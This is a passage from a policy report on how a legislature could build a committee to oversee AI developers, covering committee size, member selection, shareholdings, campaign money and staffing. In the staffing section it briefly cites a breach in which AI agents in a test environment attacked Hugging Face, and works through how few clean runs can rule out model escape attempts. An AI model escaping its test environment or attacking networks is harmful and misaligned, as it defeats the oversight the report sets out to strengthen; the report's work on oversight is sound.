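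A strong chair may not offset the drawbacks of a large committee either. In about half of the sessions, the best solo player became the group's leader, announced its decisions and broke ties. These groups did no better than the leaderless ones, and having a leader did not clearly change the effect of size. But the leaders had just met their groups and had little real authority, so the finding is weak evidence about experienced committee chairs.

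Blinder and Morgan offer several explanations for the small effect of size. The best number might be about six, with four and eight equally far from it, or four and eight might be too close together to show a difference. Their students also all did the same job, whereas extra members could still be useful in larger groups if they specialised. This last explanation matters for AI oversight because members specialise when a committee assigns each of them a developer to follow.

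Larger groups do have one clear advantage, which is that they remember more. Michael Saks, a psychologist and law professor, showed a videotaped trial to groups of six or twelve people and asked each group for a verdict. According to a Florida Institute of Technology page, the groups of twelve argued more, recalled more of the evidence and decided more consistently, while members of the groups of six took part more equally and were happier with the discussion. An AI committee also needs good recall, since it may have to notice that an executive's answer in October contradicts one from March. But staff can keep a searchable transcript, which would be more reliable than the memories of six extra members.

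*Central Banking by Committee* (Sibert, 2006) reviews research on groups from economics and other social sciences. It documents that people put in less effort as a group grows, unless others can identify and evaluate their contributions. It also suggests that discussion tends to make committees more extreme, and that members who strive for consensus may stop considering alternatives. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the best size for an interest-rate committee may be little more than five members. It also recommends giving the committee a clear goal and publishing how each member voted.

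Most countries have chosen somewhat larger committees. Blinder and Morgan report that monetary policy committees range from three to twenty-one members and average about seven, and that odd numbers are much more common than even ones. Such comparisons can't establish which size works best, because countries choose a size for many reasons. Nitsch, Berger and Lybek (2008), in *Central Bank boards around the world*, treat these differences in size as something to explain.

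Legislators differ from central bankers and students in ways that affect all these findings. The students earned more when their group did better, but a legislator may gain from a hearing that embarrasses the other party even if nobody learns anything. Central bankers have a target and soon find out whether they missed it, whereas members of an AI committee may never discover whether a model that worried them was dangerous.

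If members always vote with their party, the larger party decides every vote on a committee split 6–5, and adding members in the same proportion doesn't change the results. The jury theorem is therefore useful only when legislators are willing to follow the evidence, for example on whether a developer's account of an incident was accurate. It is much less useful for deciding whether to pause a company's training runs, since that also depends on legislators' values and which risks they are prepared to accept.

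Of the findings on monetary committees, those on effort probably apply best to AI oversight bodies. Legislators have less time than central bankers, and voters rarely notice whether their legislators have read the documents. The case that the best size is under ten members is much weaker here, because a monetary committee makes one kind of decision and has a large staff to prepare it.

### How large committees are now

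The table compares some of the bodies that deal with AI and a few others. For the permanent US committees, it gives the seats allotted in January 2025, which will change in the new Congress. The European Parliament set its figures in 2024.

| Body | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks' monetary policy committees | About 7 on average | Setting interest rates |
| UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | 11 | Scrutiny |
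| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Up to 12 | Scrutiny |
| UK Modernisation Committee | 14 | Commons procedure |
| US Senate Homeland Security Committee | 15 | Scrutiny and bills |
| US Senate Intelligence Committee | 17 | Scrutiny and bills |
| US House AI Task Force (2024) | 24 | Study |
| US Senate Commerce Committee | 28 | Scrutiny and bills |
| UK House of Commons bill committees | 16 to 50 | Bills |
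| European Parliament internal market committee | 52 | Scrutiny and bills |
| US House Energy and Commerce Committee | 54 | Scrutiny and bills |
| European Parliament civil liberties committee | 75 | Scrutiny and bills |

The range for bill committees comes from the UK Parliament's record of its standing orders. The figure for the Modernisation Committee comes from Howes's *The Modernisation Committee*, which notes that the committee is larger than most Commons select committees.

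Committees that vote on bills are mostly larger than those that only scrutinise. This makes sense because the chamber may reverse a bill committee's amendments if the committee's members don't reflect the chamber. A committee that only investigates has less need to reflect the chamber, so it can be smaller.

Official membership figures can also exceed the number of people who take part. The Congressional Research Service, which does non-partisan research for Congress, counts every seat assigned to a party in its tables of House committees, including seats the party left empty.

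### Why the House of Commons settled on eleven

The Commons has long worried about oversized committees. UK Parliament's record shows that by 1852 a select committee needed special permission to have more than fifteen members. In 1979, when the House created its modern committees to shadow government departments, most had nine or eleven members.

The pressure to expand committees came from MPs who wanted a seat. In 2002 a Commons committee on modernisation recommended a standard size of fifteen, which would have let up to fifty more MPs take part. The House did not adopt the proposal, but in 2005 it enlarged six committees to fourteen (Kelly and Uberoi, 2019, *Evolution and changing composition of departmental select committees*). The committee chairs complained that they had never asked for the increase and that it had become harder to replace members who left.

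The House of Commons Reform Committee's *Rebuilding the House* (2009) proposed capping departmental committees at eleven members, with extra places where smaller parties had a legitimate claim. The Reform Committee is better known as the Wright Committee, after its chair, the Labour MP Tony Wright.

It mainly argued that the House had created more places than MPs could fill. Over thirty years the number of places on all committees had grown from 275 to 576, while the number of MPs willing and able to serve had not changed. Many MPs therefore sat on two or more committees. To fill the gaps, parties had appointed ministers' parliamentary aides and opposition spokespeople, whom the House had meant to keep off select committees. Some members had stopped attending and nobody had replaced them.

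Chairs also said that their committees had become unwieldy and that it was hard to create a common purpose. The Wright Committee feared that backbenchers were starting to see a committee place as "a burden best avoided". It wanted fewer committees with less overlap, and clear consequences for members who were absent without good reason.

The report somewhat overstated how much individual committees had grown. It said the standard committee had grown to fourteen members, but according to Kelly and Uberoi most departmental committees had eleven throughout. The growth in the total number of committee places is more convincing evidence that the House had spread its members too thin.

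Several committees still had more than eleven members after the 2010 election, but the cap had taken hold by 2015, when all the departmental committees had returned to eleven except Northern Ireland's, which had thirteen.

It is harder to tell whether having fewer members improved the committees' work. In 2013 another Commons committee reviewed the Wright reforms and concluded that select committees had become more effective, according to UK Parliament's *Commons Committee urges further reform of the House of Commons*. But the House had started electing chairs and members at about the same time, and the reviewing committee credited those elections with making the system more open and democratic. The effect of having fewer members therefore can't be separated from the effect of choosing them differently.

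The Wright Committee's reasoning applies to Congress in one important respect, because a new AI committee would compete for members with every committee that already deals with AI. Each of its members would have to give less time to another committee or rarely attend the new one.

### Reasons to add seats

Party balance is the most common reason to enlarge a committee, but large parties gain little from the extra seats. The Democrats will soon hold 56% of Senate seats. The closest they can get to that share is 6–5 (55%) on a committee of eleven and 16–12 (57%) on a committee of 28.

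The majority may want a margin of more than one seat. The Congressional Research Service's *House Legislative Procedures and House Committee Organization* lists the size and party ratio of House committees among the tools the majority party uses to control policy. On a committee split 6–5, one member who votes with the other side can change the outcome. The Wright Committee gave an example from the 1990s, when committees still elected their own chairs. The Employment Committee removed its returning chair and chose another member of the same party. With a 6–5 split, the five minority members needed only one ally, who could be the candidate they preferred from the majority party.

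For oversight, this is an argument for a narrow margin. If the whole committee votes on subpoenas, one majority member who thinks a developer is hiding something can join the minority and force the developer to hand over the documents. But a narrow margin is also fragile. If a majority member on a 6–5 committee has to step aside because of shares in an AI company, the vote becomes 5–5.

Small parties have a better claim to extra seats. Each of the eleven places on a Commons committee represents about 59 MPs, so a party with fewer than thirty will usually get none. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, found the results inconsistent. Earlier in the current Parliament, three of Plaid Cymru's four MPs sat on the Welsh Affairs Committee, but only one of the Scottish National Party's nine sat on the Scottish Affairs Committee. Reform UK had five MPs and no select committee seats. Rosie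 Duffield, an independent, got a place on the Women and Equalities Committee because the Conservatives gave one up.

Enlarging the whole committee is an inefficient way to give a small party a seat. A party with five MPs would be entitled to half a seat only if the committee had at least 65 members. Reserving one or two extra places, as the Wright Committee proposed, is simpler. The Commons did something similar when it set up the Northern Ireland committee in 1994. Kelly and Uberoi describe how the Procedure Committee first suggested sixteen members. The government settled on thirteen, which left room for every Northern Irish party and a government majority, and warned that a larger committee would be more unwieldy.

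Regional balance matters less for a body that oversees developers. Data centre locations and their effects on electricity prices matter far more to some regions than others, but a model that helps someone attack a computer network is a danger everywhere, and its test results mean the same thing in every constituency. Regional seats would also favour members whose districts want investment from the companies they oversee.

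Links to other committees are more useful. As noted earlier, it would take sixteen members to give each party a seat from every Senate committee that deals with AI. Under the assumptions behind the table of working hours, each member would need about 156 hours, which just fits within 160. But people who already serve on a demanding committee are the least likely to have 160 hours.

A UK House of Commons standing order offers a more compact model. It provides for a committee of seven to fourteen MPs, each of whom must already belong to at least one select committee on a set list, so one member can represent several committees. An AI committee could likewise reserve four or five seats for members who also sit on another relevant committee and fill the rest with members who have more time.

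A larger committee also keeps more of its knowledge when members leave. The Commons replaced over forty select committee members in the 2008–09 session, often because they had become ministers or opposition spokespeople. If four members leave, a committee of eleven still has seven who remember the earlier evidence, while a committee of seven has only three.

Eleven members is a reasonable starting point for a committee whose main job is to investigate developers. That allows for a chair and ten members to share the work, the minimum in the first example. Adding one or two seats for small parties would do little harm. Going above about fifteen needs a specific reason, such as responsibility for bills or a measured workload that staff can't absorb.

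### Working in small groups within a larger committee

A legislature that has to accept a large committee for political reasons can still use quorum and subcommittee rules to let smaller groups do most of the work.

A quorum is the number of members who must be present for a meeting to count. In the US House, a committee may take testimony with as few as two members present, but it needs a majority to send a bill to the floor. In the Commons, a select committee of eleven needs only three members present, but the Wright Committee reported that some committees still struggled to maintain a quorum.

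A low quorum works well for interviewing engineers or visiting a laboratory, where two or three well-prepared members may learn more than eleven. It is risky for decisions, partly because three members might all come from one party. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three members is right 65% of the time, compared with 75% among eleven. The founding rules could therefore let two members, one from each side, take evidence but require a majority of the whole committee to issue a subpoena or approve a report.

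The rules should also cover vacant seats. The House resolution that created the January 6 committee in 2021 provided for thirteen members, but only nine served after party leaders clashed over the nominees. People the committee subpoenaed argued in court that it was not properly constituted. Judges rejected the argument, but answering it took time and legal work. A resolution that allows "up to" a set number of members, and defines the quorum as a share of those actually appointed, leaves less room for such a challenge.

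Subcommittees reduce the hours that members must spend together. In the table's committee of twenty, each member spends 130 hours on joint work, including 60 on rounds of questions. If the committee splits into two panels of ten and each holds half of the 36 hearings, a member spends only 15 hours on questions, because each member attends fewer hearings and each hearing is shorter. Each member's total load falls from 160 hours to 115.

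There is some evidence that people also work better in smaller groups. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Twelve (not so) angry men* argues that the members of a twelve-person jury rarely contribute equally or efficiently. Smaller panels also make it more obvious when someone hasn't prepared.

In 1997, after the government combined the environment and transport departments, the House of Commons merged the corresponding committees into one with seventeen members to oversee the new department, as Kelly and Uberoi recount. The committee appointed two subcommittees, each with its own chair, to cover environment and transport. The enlarged education and employment committee did the same for its subjects.

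An AI committee should probably give each panel half of the developers rather than copy that division by subject. If one panel handled cyber-attacks and another biological risks, both would need to question the same developers about the same models, and neither would see a company's safety work as a whole. A panel with its own set of developers could follow them through successive models and compare what they promised before a release with what happened afterwards.

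The full committee would still need to meet when an incident involved companies overseen by both panels, as another attack like the one on Hugging Face might. It would also need to hear both panels' findings before approving a report, since a practice that looks normal at one developer may look careless compared with its competitors' practices.

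## Choosing members: expertise, party balance and conflicts of interest

Party leaders decide who sits on most legislative committees. Some legislatures instead fill seats by election or tie them to other posts. The selection method affects how freely members can criticise the government or their own leaders.

### Who picks the members

In the US House, each party's steering committee proposes members for the standing committees, and the party and then the full House approve the list. Party leaders have extra influence on the steering committees, and the Speaker appoints the members of select committees directly.

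A leader with this power can remove an inconvenient chair. In January 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner told CBS that Johnson had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, though Johnson denied that Trump was behind the decision. Jim Himes later accused Turner's replacement, Rick Crawford, of keeping the committee out of the Nvidia interviews.

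A Speaker can also shape the other party's side of a select committee. In 2021 Nancy Pelosi rejected two of the five Republicans nominated to the January 6 committee, and the Republican leader withdrew the other three. Two years later Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept the Democrats Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell off the Intelligence Committee. The resolution for an AI committee should let each party choose its own members, and allow nominees to be rejected only on listed grounds, such as an undisclosed financial interest.

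British party managers used to have similar power over House of Commons committees. In 2001 Labour's whips, who enforce party discipline, left two outspoken chairs off the new lists of committee members. MPs voted the lists down, and both chairs returned. Since 2010 the parties have agreed which party chairs each committee, and all MPs have elected the chair from that party's candidates by secret ballot. Each party's MPs elect the party's other committee members from among themselves.

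A chair who needs votes from several parties has a reason to be fair to all of them, and the prime minister cannot simply dismiss an elected chair. But the chair may still want to become a minister, and so may avoid embarrassing the government. Elections also favour well-known MPs over those who know the subject.

Reserving seats on a committee for members of other committees protects those committees' interests. The House and Senate intelligence committees, for example, must each include members of their chamber's appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees. Party leaders still choose which of those members serve, so reserved seats add knowledge but little independence from the leaders.

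Ex officio members, who sit because they hold another post, are harder for a leader to hand-pick. When House Democrats set up their AI commission, the senior Democrats on two committees became ex officio co-chairs, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced three more. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) adds that every House Democrat could take part. Open participation suits a study group, but a committee with subpoena power needs a fixed voting membership.

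Electing an investigating committee's members in the chamber gives it the most independence. Congress is unlikely to adopt this method soon, because its leaders would have to give up power. They could more easily let the members elect their own chair.

Balance between the parties does not guarantee a range of opinion on AI. In the 2026 congressional elections, two funding networks with opposite aims each supported candidates from both parties. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, supported the California Democrat Jimmy Panetta. A committee with six Democrats and five Republicans could therefore consist almost entirely of people who agree on how strictly to regulate developers.

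A committee also needs both parties to believe that it has a purpose beyond the next election. Hickenlooper (2026) argued in his letter to the candidates for Senate leader that a select committee would position Democrats "as the party Americans trust". That argument may persuade Democrats to create the committee, but it gives Republicans a reason to appoint their most combative members.

### Whether committees resemble their chambers

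Political scientists have two main theories of why legislatures have committees, and the theories give different advice on who should join one.

In the distributive theory, which Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast helped to develop, legislators seek committee seats that let them serve their constituents. Those from farming districts join the agriculture committee and protect farm subsidies. Other members accept this because they get the same freedom on their own committees. By this logic, an AI committee would attract members with chip factories, data centres or developers' offices in their districts, and would probably favour the industry.

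Legislators often don't know what a law will do. In Keith Krehbiel's informational theory (*Information and Legislative Organization*, 1991), a chamber therefore asks some of its members to find out and tell the rest. An unnamed senior House Democrat gave almost the same reason for supporting an AI select committee, calling it "a waste" for their own staff to study AI at length when the new panel could "do that work for me" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

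This arrangement works only if the chamber can believe the committee. Thomas Gilligan and Krehbiel published a mathematical version in 1987, in which a law's outcome depends on its text and on a fact that only the committee knows. The fact's value can be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *b* be the distance on that scale between the outcome the committee wants and the one the chamber wants.

The committee can't credibly report the exact fact, because the chamber expects it to exaggerate in its own favour. It can only send rough messages, such as "low" or "high". The greatest number of different messages the chamber can believe is the largest whole number *N* for which

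2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

The chamber's average squared error is then

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

With no useful information, *N* is 1 and the error is 1/12. The table shows how much of that error the committee removes.

| Distance between committee and chamber (*b*) | Messages the chamber can believe | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

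An expert committee can therefore be useless to a chamber that distrusts its aims, whether the committee's members all support the industry or all want to ban advanced AI. The model assumes, though, that the chamber cannot check what the committee reports. Published transcripts and test results make checking easier, so they matter most when a committee's opinions differ from the chamber's. In later work, Gilligan and Krehbiel found that a committee with members on both sides of the chamber's position can inform the chamber better than a one-sided committee can.

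Researchers have tested the two theories by asking whether committee members differ from their colleagues. In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?* (1990), Krehbiel used interest groups' ratings of legislators' votes to compare House committees with the full chamber. Few committees differed significantly, which favours the informational theory.

Other researchers disputed his method. Richard Hall and Bernard Grofman argued in the same year that general voting scores can hide bias on a committee's own subject. They also argued that bias should appear mainly where a committee controls benefits for particular groups, as in agriculture. John Londregan and James Snyder (1994) allowed for errors in the scores and found that a substantial minority of committees differed from their chambers. E. Scott Adler and John Lapinski (1997) looked at constituencies instead of votes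 and found that several committees, including agriculture and armed services, had unusually many members from districts with a strong interest in the committee's work.

These results suggest that the danger depends on what the committee can hand out. A committee that decides where to build data centres can direct benefits to members' districts, much as an agriculture committee can, but one that examines safety tests has few local benefits to offer. Giving a safety committee no say over subsidies or construction would make it less attractive to members who mainly want investment for their districts.

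### Whether to require technical expertise

Few legislators have a technical education. The U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025) names at least twelve members with engineering degrees. Twelve would be about 3% of the 431 sitting members that the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) reports for the following month.

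An engineering degree is a poor measure of whether someone understands AI. A list of House members with engineering degrees would include Raja Krishnamoorthi, who studied mechanical engineering and then became a lawyer. It would leave out Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, and Bill Foster, a physicist, both of whom have pressed House Democratic leaders for an AI committee. Jay Obernolte, who led the House AI task force with Lieu, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, which is rare among members. In the Commons, Chi Onwurah worked as an electrical engineer and for the telecoms regulator before she entered Parliament.

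Most legislatures set no professional qualifications for their members because voters are supposed to decide who is fit to represent them. In 1969 the US Supreme Court held that the House could not exclude an elected member who met the Constitution's requirements on age, citizenship and residence. A chamber has more freedom in filling committee seats, but a degree requirement would shrink an already small pool, and somebody would have to decide which degrees count. It would also favour people who had worked in the industry and still had personal or financial ties to it.

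An AI committee also needs legal and legislative skills. An engineer may notice that a safety test was too easy, while a former prosecutor may notice that a witness has avoided the question. Incoming representatives Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote major state laws on AI. They may know more than most engineers about which rules companies resist and where a statute's wording fails.

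Training can substitute for a degree. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and former car dealer, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Few members will go that far, but a committee could require members to take a few days of instruction before its first hearing, including a chance to run a model evaluation themselves. The chair should use several teachers, so that members don't all learn a single developer's account of the risks.

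Training can't make members do the reading afterwards. Party leaders can judge members' willingness to do this work from their attendance, their past questions to witnesses and whether they followed up on poor answers. A member's record is a better guide than a degree because it shows how they behave on a committee, but relying on it disadvantages new members, who have no record.

Parties could also choose volunteers. Three House Democrats started an AI safety and innovation caucus, an informal group of legislators, in November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Its members would be obvious candidates. Volunteers are more likely to stay interested, but under the distributive theory they may also have a stake in the result. Leaders could ask each volunteer to state briefly what they want to investigate, then compare the answer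 with the volunteer's investments and donors.

A sensible rule would require training for every member and reserve no seats for scientists. If a committee of eleven has no member who can follow a technical argument, leaders should replace at least one member. Otherwise, the committee can hire specialists as staff.

### Shares in AI companies

At least 106 members of Congress, or about one in five, belong to households with investments in AI developers or their suppliers, according to The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*. As of 17 September 2026, the holdings were worth between $82.8 million and $325 million, a wide range because members report values in broad bands. *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026) made a slightly earlier count and found 105 members and somewhat lower values.

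Two households hold roughly half of the total. Pelosi's holds $28.4 million to $134.9 million, and that of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, holds $8.5 million to $38 million. Pelosi is retiring, but Gottheimer is one of the co-chairs Jeffries announced for the House Democrats' AI commission. He has said that a third party manages his investments and that he does not make the decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested*. That answers the charge that he trades on what he learns, but he still has an interest in the companies' success because he knows what he owns.

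In September Gottheimer co-sponsored a bill asking a federal standards agency to develop voluntary guidelines for tracking AI agents. Critics called the guidelines too weak. His shares give opponents an easy way to dismiss anything he proposes, but they don't prove that he chose a weak bill to protect his investment. Common Dreams notes that some heavily invested members support stronger regulation.

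At least 44 members of Congress who own AI shares sit on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, chips or trade with China. The Nation also reports that about one in five members of the key committees owns AI shares, the same proportion as in Congress as a whole. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, has some ten investors among its 54 seats. Investors therefore do not seem more likely than other members to join these committees. They are so common in Congress that eleven members drawn at random would include at least one investor about 91% of the time.

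US law allows members of Congress to own shares in companies they oversee. They must disclose a trade within 30 days of learning of it and no later than 45 days after it takes place, according to WSOC-TV's *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, Supreme Court*. British MPs must register any shareholding worth more than £70,000 or exceeding 15% of a company, and must declare relevant interests in committee.

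Disclosure excludes no one from the committee, but it often comes too late. Kadoa's *Who in Washington Owns and Trades Nvidia Stock* counts 192 Nvidia trades by 37 members of Congress since January 2025. By its figures, Nvidia's share price fell 48% from its October high to 20 November, a period that included the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and rose 33% on 23 November, when the board reinstated him. A holding worth $100,000 at the high would have fallen to about $52,000 and recovered to $69,000 before a 45-day disclosure deadline had passed.

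Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a decision, works when the conflict is narrow. April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat on the House Science Committee, reported a family trust's interest of up to $500,000 in Zephyr AI, a drug-development company. She could avoid matters involving that company and still do the rest of her job. But a member with shares in Microsoft and Amazon would miss most of the work of a committee that oversees a handful of developers, because Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

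Excluding all investors would leave about four-fifths of Congress to choose from, enough to fill the committee's seats, but it would rule out some informed people. Gottheimer, for example, was the senior Democrat on the intelligence subcommittee for cyber matters when the commission started, and that experience would be useful in an inquiry into agents that attack computer networks.

Such members can stay if they divest, meaning they sell their shares. Congress has so far focused on restricting trading instead. In July the House passed a bill that would have barred members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying publicly traded shares, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress*. Members could have kept the shares they already owned, and the Senate rejected the bill in September, according to Common Dreams' *Nvidia Scandal, Trump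 Trades Show Urgent 'Need for Stock Ownership Ban'*. A ban limited to public markets would also not cover private purchases. For example, the husband of Lisa McClain, a senior House Republican, bought up to $250,000 of private stock in Elon Musk's xAI.

In early December House Republicans prepared a broader bill that would also cover the president, the vice-president and the Supreme Court. It would ban purchases and require seven days' notice of sales. Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, has promised a comprehensive ban in January.

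An AI committee doesn't have to wait for either. Its founding resolution could require members and their immediate families to sell individual shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud providers within 60 days of joining, and to keep only broad index funds. These funds still include AI companies, but a member would gain much less from protecting any one of them. Members who sell may face a large tax bill. Executive branch officials who must sell can postpone theirs, and Congress could let its own members do the same.

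### Campaign money, data centres and future jobs

People at two of the companies that a committee would oversee have funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. Brockman gave $25 million. Public First, which Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund, spent more than $63 million.

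| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Some of those it supported | Jimmy Panetta, Ben McAdams, Darline Graham | Valerie Foushee, Celeste Maloy, Alex Bores |

The success rates are a weak measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its largest efforts failed or had mixed results. It spent more than $4.1 million on Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Its most prominent success was defeating Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. It spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy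 the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI political committees are changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

Money from supporters of regulation also creates a conflict. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and another co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, was among Public First's main beneficiaries. She may sincerely want stricter rules, but she also has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. Rules she favours could also hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

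US law lets groups of this kind spend unlimited amounts if they report the spending and don't coordinate it with a candidate. The usual remedies for shareholdings don't work well for this spending, because a candidate can't return an advertisement that somebody else bought. Excluding everyone who benefited would let a developer keep a critic off the committee by paying for an advertisement supporting the critic. It would also exclude Wiener and Rutinel, two of the new members who know most about AI legislation, because Public First helped them both.

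Disclosure is more useful here than recusal. Before each hearing, the clerk could publish how much the witness's company, its executives and the groups they fund have spent for or against each committee member. Members could still question the witness, and the audience could judge whether the money had influenced them. Recusal makes sense for a member who personally solicited money from a company while the committee was investigating it.

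Data centres are harder to treat as a conflict of interest, because legislators are supposed to stand up for their district on jobs and electricity prices, and no rule prevents them from doing so. Local interests can also work against the industry. In 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A member whose district is negotiating with a particular developer should say so at the start of any hearing that involves the company. The chair can also assign the member a different developer to follow.

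The prospect of a job with a developer can influence members years before they leave. Former US representatives must wait one year before they lobby Congress, and former senators two, but they can advise a developer immediately if they don't lobby. Members of Congress who negotiate for a private job while in office must report it and step aside from matters that affect the employer. In Britain, Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 while still an MP. As prime minister, he had set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

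Members of an AI committee could agree not to work for any developer, or for any group that a developer funds, for two years after leaving. Some informed people might decline a seat on those terms, but they would be the ones who most wanted to keep the option of joining the industry. The committee would lose some knowledge, but also much of the risk that members favor developers they hope to work for. A lifetime ban would deter many more people and add little benefit once a member's contacts and information are out of date.

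### Who can keep a member away from secrets

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, so the executive branch can't keep them off a committee by denying them one. But the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Whoever appoints a committee's members has more power to exclude people. In 2023, House Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell off the House Intelligence Committee.

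In Britain, the prime minister nominates all nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies. Each House then votes on them. The committee elects its own chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, but the committee chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. The party suspended Lewis from its parliamentary group. Within a week of electing him, the committee published its delayed report on Russia, so even members nominated by the prime minister could act independently once they could choose their own chair.

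An AI committee that needs intelligence about foreign attacks should avoid giving the government a veto over its members. If officials object to a member, they could send written reasons to the chair and the senior member of the other party, who would decide together. Until the two agreed, the challenged member would keep the seat and miss only the disputed briefing.

Developers have a similar veto wherever access is voluntary. A company could invite sympathetic members to its laboratory and tell a critic that the visit was full, or demand a confidentiality agreement that the critic would refuse to sign. The committee can prevent this by accepting an invitation only if every member may attend or read the same documents.

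Companies have reason to worry about leaks. In 2018 a Commons committee investigating Facebook obtained internal documents that a California court had sealed, and its chair, Damian Collins, published many of them. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs from being sued over such publication, and members of Congress have similar protection for what they say in official proceedings. A developer must therefore rely on the chamber to punish a member who reveals a trade secret without good reason. The committee's rules should set a penalty in advance, such as six months without access to confidential documents, and require a vote of the whole committee to impose it.

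## Hiring staff and technical advisers

Members choose what a committee investigates, but staff do most of the investigating. A member with three hours a week for AI can't read a developer's safety report closely, compare it with the previous one and work out which claims nobody has checked. One full-time analyst works about 1,700 hours a year, nearly three times the total hours available to the whole committee in the earlier workload example.

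### What staff do in an inquiry

If a committee wanted to investigate the Hugging Face breach, its staff would start by identifying the issue. Someone with security experience would ask why the test environment had any route to the internet. That is a good first question because the company should have records that show the reason.

A lawyer then drafts the request for documents. A good request names particular records, such as the network settings of the test environment, the messages the agents exchanged, the alerts from monitoring software and the emails in which engineers decided what to do. The lawyer needs an engineer's help to write that list. A request for "all documents about the incident" lets the company decide what counts, and the company may send thousands of useless pages. The request should also tell the company to preserve its logs, in case it deletes them on a schedule.

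When the documents arrive, a security engineer can reconstruct the attack from the logs. Safety reports need a reader who knows machine learning, because their figures are easy to misread. Say a developer ran a model 100 times and it never tried to escape. If the chance of an attempt on each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The chance of seeing no escape attempts in *n* runs is still about 5% when the probability *p* of an attempt on each run is 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs therefore can't rule out a 3% rate, which would mean 30,000 attempts a day at a million runs a day.

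Staff next brief the members, ideally in a few pages that separate what happened from what the company claims, and draft questions for them. In the US House, a member typically has five minutes to question a witness, which is enough for perhaps four questions, so each should be hard to answer vaguely. A witness can simply answer yes to "Was your test environment secure?", so it is better to ask "Who approved its internet connection, and when?" and check the answer against the documents. A former prosecutor or investigative journalist is likely to write better questions than an engineer, though the engineer should read them before the hearing.

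The last step is to follow up after the hearing. Witnesses often promise to send details in writing, and somebody has to list those promises, chase the replies and compare them with the logs and earlier testimony. This work is easy to skip once the press has moved on.

A minimum team for this work might have seven people:

| Post | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| Staff director | Plans inquiries and agrees priorities with the chair and the other party |
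| Lawyer | Drafts requests and subpoenas, and answers claims that documents are privileged |
| Two investigators | Interview witnesses, build timelines and chase replies; if one leaves, the other knows the case |
| Model evaluation specialist | Judges whether a developer's tests support its claims |
| Security engineer | Reads logs and checks how a developer protects its models and test environments |
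| Records manager | Protects confidential files and keeps transcripts and promises searchable |

A committee that can afford only four staff should keep the lawyer, one investigator and both technical specialists, and let the lawyer run the team. It can borrow administrative help from elsewhere in the legislature more easily than it can borrow someone who understands model evaluations.

### How many people do this work now

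Congress's public payroll records list committee employees by name and job title but not by subject, so there is no reliable count of those who work on AI. U.S. House standing committees employed roughly 1,100 people in the mid-2010s, an average of under sixty each, to cover everything in their jurisdictions. A select committee in the British House of Commons usually has fewer than ten staff, so even one full-time AI specialist would be a large share of the business committee's team.

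The agencies that these committees question, and often depend on for technical evidence, have larger staffs. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

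Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

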